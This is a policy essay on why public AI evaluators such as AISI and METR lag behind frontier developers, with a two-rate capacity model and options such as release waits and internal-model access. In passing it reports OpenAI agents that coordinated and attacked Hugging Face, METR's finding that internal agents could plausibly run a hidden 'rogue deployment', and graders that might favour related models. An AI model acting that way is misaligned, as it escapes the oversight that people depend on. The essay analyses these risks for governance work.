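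Unwritten know-how includes which scaffold suits a model and which low scores come from a broken tool. People take this knowledge with them when they change jobs, so a public body's knowledge is about as current as its latest recruit's. The delay stays fixed if people keep moving at a steady rate, but it grows if techniques start to change faster than people move. Writing more down would not be enough, because companies also withhold what they have written. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

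Only the premise about budgets predicts a widening lag by itself, and governments can address it by planning for growth or adding money between spending reviews. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that the latest British budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but it does not give the share for testing. The premise also assumes that a model with twice the capability costs about twice as much to test, which may well be false.

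### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Legal scholars made a similar argument long before frontier AI. In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described the "pacing problem" as technology moving faster than governance and regulation. Technology Liberation Front's *The pacing problem, the Collingridge dilemma, technological determinism* (2018) credits the writer Larry Downes with the best explanation of it: "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally".

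Regulators can't solve this just by hurrying. Wallach and Marchant argue that rules rushed out for a new technology will probably be obsolete by the time they take effect, so traditional regulation produces either no rules or bad ones. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, Marchant proposes governing AI through soft law, meaning standards, codes and promises that governments do not directly enforce, though he admits it is far from perfect. AISI's agreements with developers are an example of soft law. They gave AISI early access without new legislation, but Anthropic could withhold Mythos 5.1 without breaking any law.

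Some of the delay is deliberate. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The pacing problem unplugged part 1* describes an "information problem" in which the risks of a technology become clear only once many people use it. Regulators who act at the first sign of a new product may waste their effort if it soon disappears, or write a rule that fits it badly.

David Collingridge described this as a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows yet what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Testing a model before release is an attempt to learn about the harm while change is still easy. Collingridge recommended choices that people could easily reverse if they turned out to be wrong, rather than giving up on control. By that standard, a model that runs only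 on its developer's servers is much easier to govern than one whose weights anyone can download.

People decide how fast to develop and sell technology. Technology Liberation Front's *Three short responses to the pacing problem* (2018) traces part of the worry that regulation lags behind technology to technological determinism, which instead treats technology as an outside force that society tries to catch up with. Governments can also slow a release, although slowing the research inside a company is harder. In 2026, an American export control directive led Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models within days.

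Another weakness of Downes' formula is that its two speeds have no common unit, because legal change can't be measured in doublings. The same problem applies to comparing the growth of a testing body with the growth of the models it tests.

### Why staff growth is a poor comparison

AISI's technical team grew from about 90 people to a little over 100 between August 2025 and June 2026. At the rate AISI estimated in February, the cyber time horizon of AI models would have doubled twice in that time. The difference in growth doesn't show that AISI fell behind by a factor of almost four, because a time horizon doesn't measure how much work evaluators have to do.

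When the horizon goes from 20 hours to 40, AISI needs some longer tasks, more tokens and perhaps more specialised people, but not twice as many testers. The extra work depends on how quickly the effort of building a task rises with its length, and no public body seems to have published figures on that.

The horizon may also exaggerate how quickly models improve at real work. Naam found that the length of research tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Headcount is also a poor measure of capacity, because a tester who starts with Inspect and a library of finished tests can do more than one who started from scratch in 2023.

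### A model with two growth rates

It is more useful to compare the evaluation work that needs doing with the public capacity to do it. Suppose that the work doubles every *w* months and capacity doubles every *c* months. If the work starts at R times capacity, then after *t* months the ratio is:

R × 2^(t/w − t/c)

The gap closes if capacity doubles faster than the workload and widens if it doubles more slowly. If a body can initially do only a quarter of the work it should, R is 4.

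| | Gap closes | Gap widens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work doubles every | 24 months | 9 months |
| Capacity doubles every | 12 months | 24 months |
| Work relative to capacity at the start | 4 times | 4 times |
| After one year | 2.8 times | 7.1 times |
| After two years | 2 times | 12.7 times |
| After four years | Equal | 40 times |

The rates are invented, but both cases are plausible. If the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months and each doubling adds about 15% to the work, the work doubles in 24 months. If each doubling adds about 44%, the work doubles in nine months. So a fairly small difference in how much harder tests are to build determines whether the body catches up or falls further behind.

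Capacity is the number of staff multiplied by output per person. If staff double every *s* months and output per person doubles every *p* months, capacity doubles every *c* months, where 1/*c* = 1/*s* + 1/*p*. A body whose staff and output per person each double every 24 months therefore doubles its capacity every 12 months, which is enough to close the gap in the first case. In the other case, if staff still double every 24 months, output per person would have to double every 14.4 months just to stop the gap from growing.

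The model treats all work as equally important, which it isn't. A body that can do only a quarter of the work would presumably test hacking and biology and skip less dangerous fields, so a growing gap might do little harm at first. The model also leaves out the developer's head start, because even a body with enough capacity for every test would have to wait for the AI model it is testing.

### Checking can be cheaper than building

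A public evaluator doesn't have to match a developer's effort if it can check the developer's claims with less work. METR's assessment of Anthropic is an encouraging example. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for 11 weeks. They held around 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. With roughly half a year of one person's work, METR estimated how fast a leading developer was improving its models, which a much larger team could not have done without the interviews and internal data.

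Reviewing a written argument can also take few resources, because a reviewer can find a flaw in it without being able to train the model it describes. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February 2026 report, which argued that models up to Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research and development, and judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

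The effort needed to check a claim about a model depends on the claim. An evaluator can confirm that a model can break into a network by running the attack and seeing whether it works. Checking that the model can't do it requires trying about as hard as a well-funded attacker would, with a good scaffold and a lot of tokens. Safety cases often depend on claims that a model cannot or will not do something, so the checks that matter most to a regulator are often the ones that take the most work.

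A check that takes few resources can also arrive late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, 113 days later. If they had crossed it, the public would have lost almost four months of the preparation time that an early warning is supposed to provide.

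### Using AI to test AI

If models can do a growing share of an evaluator's work, public evaluation capacity can grow along with the models' capabilities. Evaluators could use AI to write tests, run them and grade the results, but AI is not equally good at all three tasks.

AI agents look most promising for running tests. In its November account of research acceleration, OpenAI reported that its agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks it gave them in monitoring training runs. Watching a test for faults is similar work, so public evaluators could probably get useful help with it now. The agents succeeded at only 25% of tasks in writing the code that serves models to users, so success at one kind of technical work doesn't guarantee success at another.

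Models are weaker at writing tests. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Judging a safety case likewise requires deciding whether an argument holds up, which is harder than marking a chemistry answer. These limits may not last, but it would still be risky for a government to plan to hire fewer assessors on the assumption that a model will soon be able to do their job.

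Public bodies also need good access to AI tools. If their best models are always three months behind the developers' internal ones, their productivity can still grow at the same rate, with the same delay. A shortage of computing power is more serious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times more computing power than outsiders. This is a rough figure from a social media post, but even a hundredfold difference would let a company automate far more of its testing than a public body could.

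METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. That seems reasonable for a single study. A regulator that needed free tokens for its daily work would be in a much weaker position, because the developer could reduce the supply after an unwelcome result.

The evaluator must also trust the tool. A model that grades a newer model from the same company may have similar blind spots, or may recognise the newer model's style and grade it generously. Using a grader from a different company should help, as should having people regrade some of the transcripts. But if people regrade 100 transcripts at random, they have a 37% chance of missing a fault that affects one transcript in a hundred. Human checks can therefore confirm that a grader is usually right, but they are poor at catching rare failures, and a dangerous behaviour may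 well be rare.

### Making release wait

A government could forbid developers to release a model until a public body has evaluated it. The first public result would then come before anyone could buy the model. Slow testing would cost developers sales, so they would have a strong reason to want a well-staffed evaluator, as drug companies did in 1992.

The effect depends on what happens when the evaluator is late. If the developer can release the model anyway after a fixed period, the burden of slow testing again falls on the public. Otherwise, it falls on the developer and its customers. Neither arrangement improves the tests, so a body with outdated tests could approve every model on time and learn almost nothing.

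No good published estimate of the harm from delay seems to exist. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, holding a model for 30 days would put users slightly more than a quarter of a doubling behind. Holding it for eight months, the time the American centre took to publish on DeepSeek R1, would put them more than two doublings behind. Most people could probably tolerate a short wait, but a long one could harm patients or businesses that would have benefited from the better model.

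Security concerns could be a reason for or against delaying a model's release. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre heard of more AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Holding back a model with strong hacking skills keeps it from attackers, but also from people trying to fix security weaknesses. Giving it to selected defenders first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, reduces this problem. A long delay would also give developers of open-weight models elsewhere time to catch up, and it would stop protecting anyone once they published their weights.

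A bigger gap in such a rule is that it doesn't cover models a company uses internally. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 came from a supposedly secure environment inside the company, so a ban on release would not have stopped them. According to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), the agents had been communicating and working together beforehand. In questions published by the UK Parliament, a committee chair asked the government whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the incident, or whether it was considering new legal requirements.

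A strict release rule might even make this problem worse. A company that could not sell its new model would still have good reason to use it for research, so the model could be used for longer without outside scrutiny.

Outsiders can inspect internal models if companies let them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without people's knowledge. If four competitors could give METR this access voluntarily, a government could presumably require similar access before a company puts a new model to work internally. The law would have to define when testing ends and use begins, which is difficult when researchers do both on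 the same day.

### What AISI told the prime minister

All these replies are weaker if AI speeds up model development. On 29 November 2026, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and its director of research, Nate Burnikell, warned the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, about this. AISI published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the next day at Burnham's request.

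De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. The Straits Times reported that they thought this brought recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement, "a lot closer in recent months". They were highly uncertain, but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

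Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes a warning that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". If so, a government that waits for proof before it expands its testing will start too late.

Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. AISI will publish details of proposed international standards. Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on AI safety in 2027, but conceded that the world could not wait for their leaders' summit that November. None of these steps gives AISI a legal right to see what is happening inside a company.

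### What the companies report

OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March 2026. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in May that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software. These figures do not directly measure how much faster research has become, because researchers may still have to wait days for an experiment even when the code takes seconds to write.

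METR tried to measure the speed-up using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores since October 2025 rose 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before. It guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the current acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from increasing.

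Salvaggio is sceptical, citing METR's close ties to the industry and Anthropic's approaching share sale. He also says Anthropic commissioned the report, although METR says it took no payment. The redactions are a more serious problem, because outsiders cannot check the evidence METR found most persuasive. The benchmarks also mostly contain tasks with clear answers, and Naam's comparison suggests that progress on messier work has been slower. The true speed-up could easily be closer to 1.3 than to 2, but even a smaller speed-up would shorten the time public bodies have to build new tests.

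### What faster research would do to each lag

Release lag would probably change the least. Automated tests would still take days to run if models arrived twice as often, though the queue would be longer. The results would be less useful because by then the company might already be using a much better model internally.

Test lag would worsen more. If the 4.5-month doubling time halved, the 32-hour suite would become too easy in less than seven months instead of 13.5. A team that needed nine months to build it would finish more than two months too late.

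In the two-rate model, too, the body that would have caught up in four years never does if faster progress makes evaluation work double every 12 months instead of 24. Its capacity also doubles every 12 months, so it can still do only a quarter of the work. It could catch up if AI made its own staff more productive at the same pace. But AI currently helps much more with programming than with designing good tests, so developers may gain more from it than evaluators.

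Faster research could do the most damage through knowledge lag. METR published its review of Anthropic's July models after 113 days. That delay equals 0.8 doublings at AISI's February rate for cyber tasks, and would equal 1.6 if progress were twice as fast. The same delay can therefore hide more change as progress speeds up. Companies would also have a stronger reason for secrecy, since a method that speeds up research is worth more to a competitor than almost any single model.

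Public tests may not reveal the acceleration in time. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that Mythos Preview was a one-off jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old rate. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes that much harder to believe. A public body would need regular figures from inside the companies to notice such a change early, but METR's visit ended on 29 October.

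Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report, but the report would give only a single snapshot. Monthly figures would be more useful, such as the benchmark scores of a company's best internal model and the share of research tasks its agents complete unaided. OpenAI already publishes some such numbers, so the burden on companies should be modest, and a public body would need a few good analysts rather than a team to build another cyber range. The EU's AI Office may be able to request these figures now if it can show it needs them to check compliance with the AI Act.
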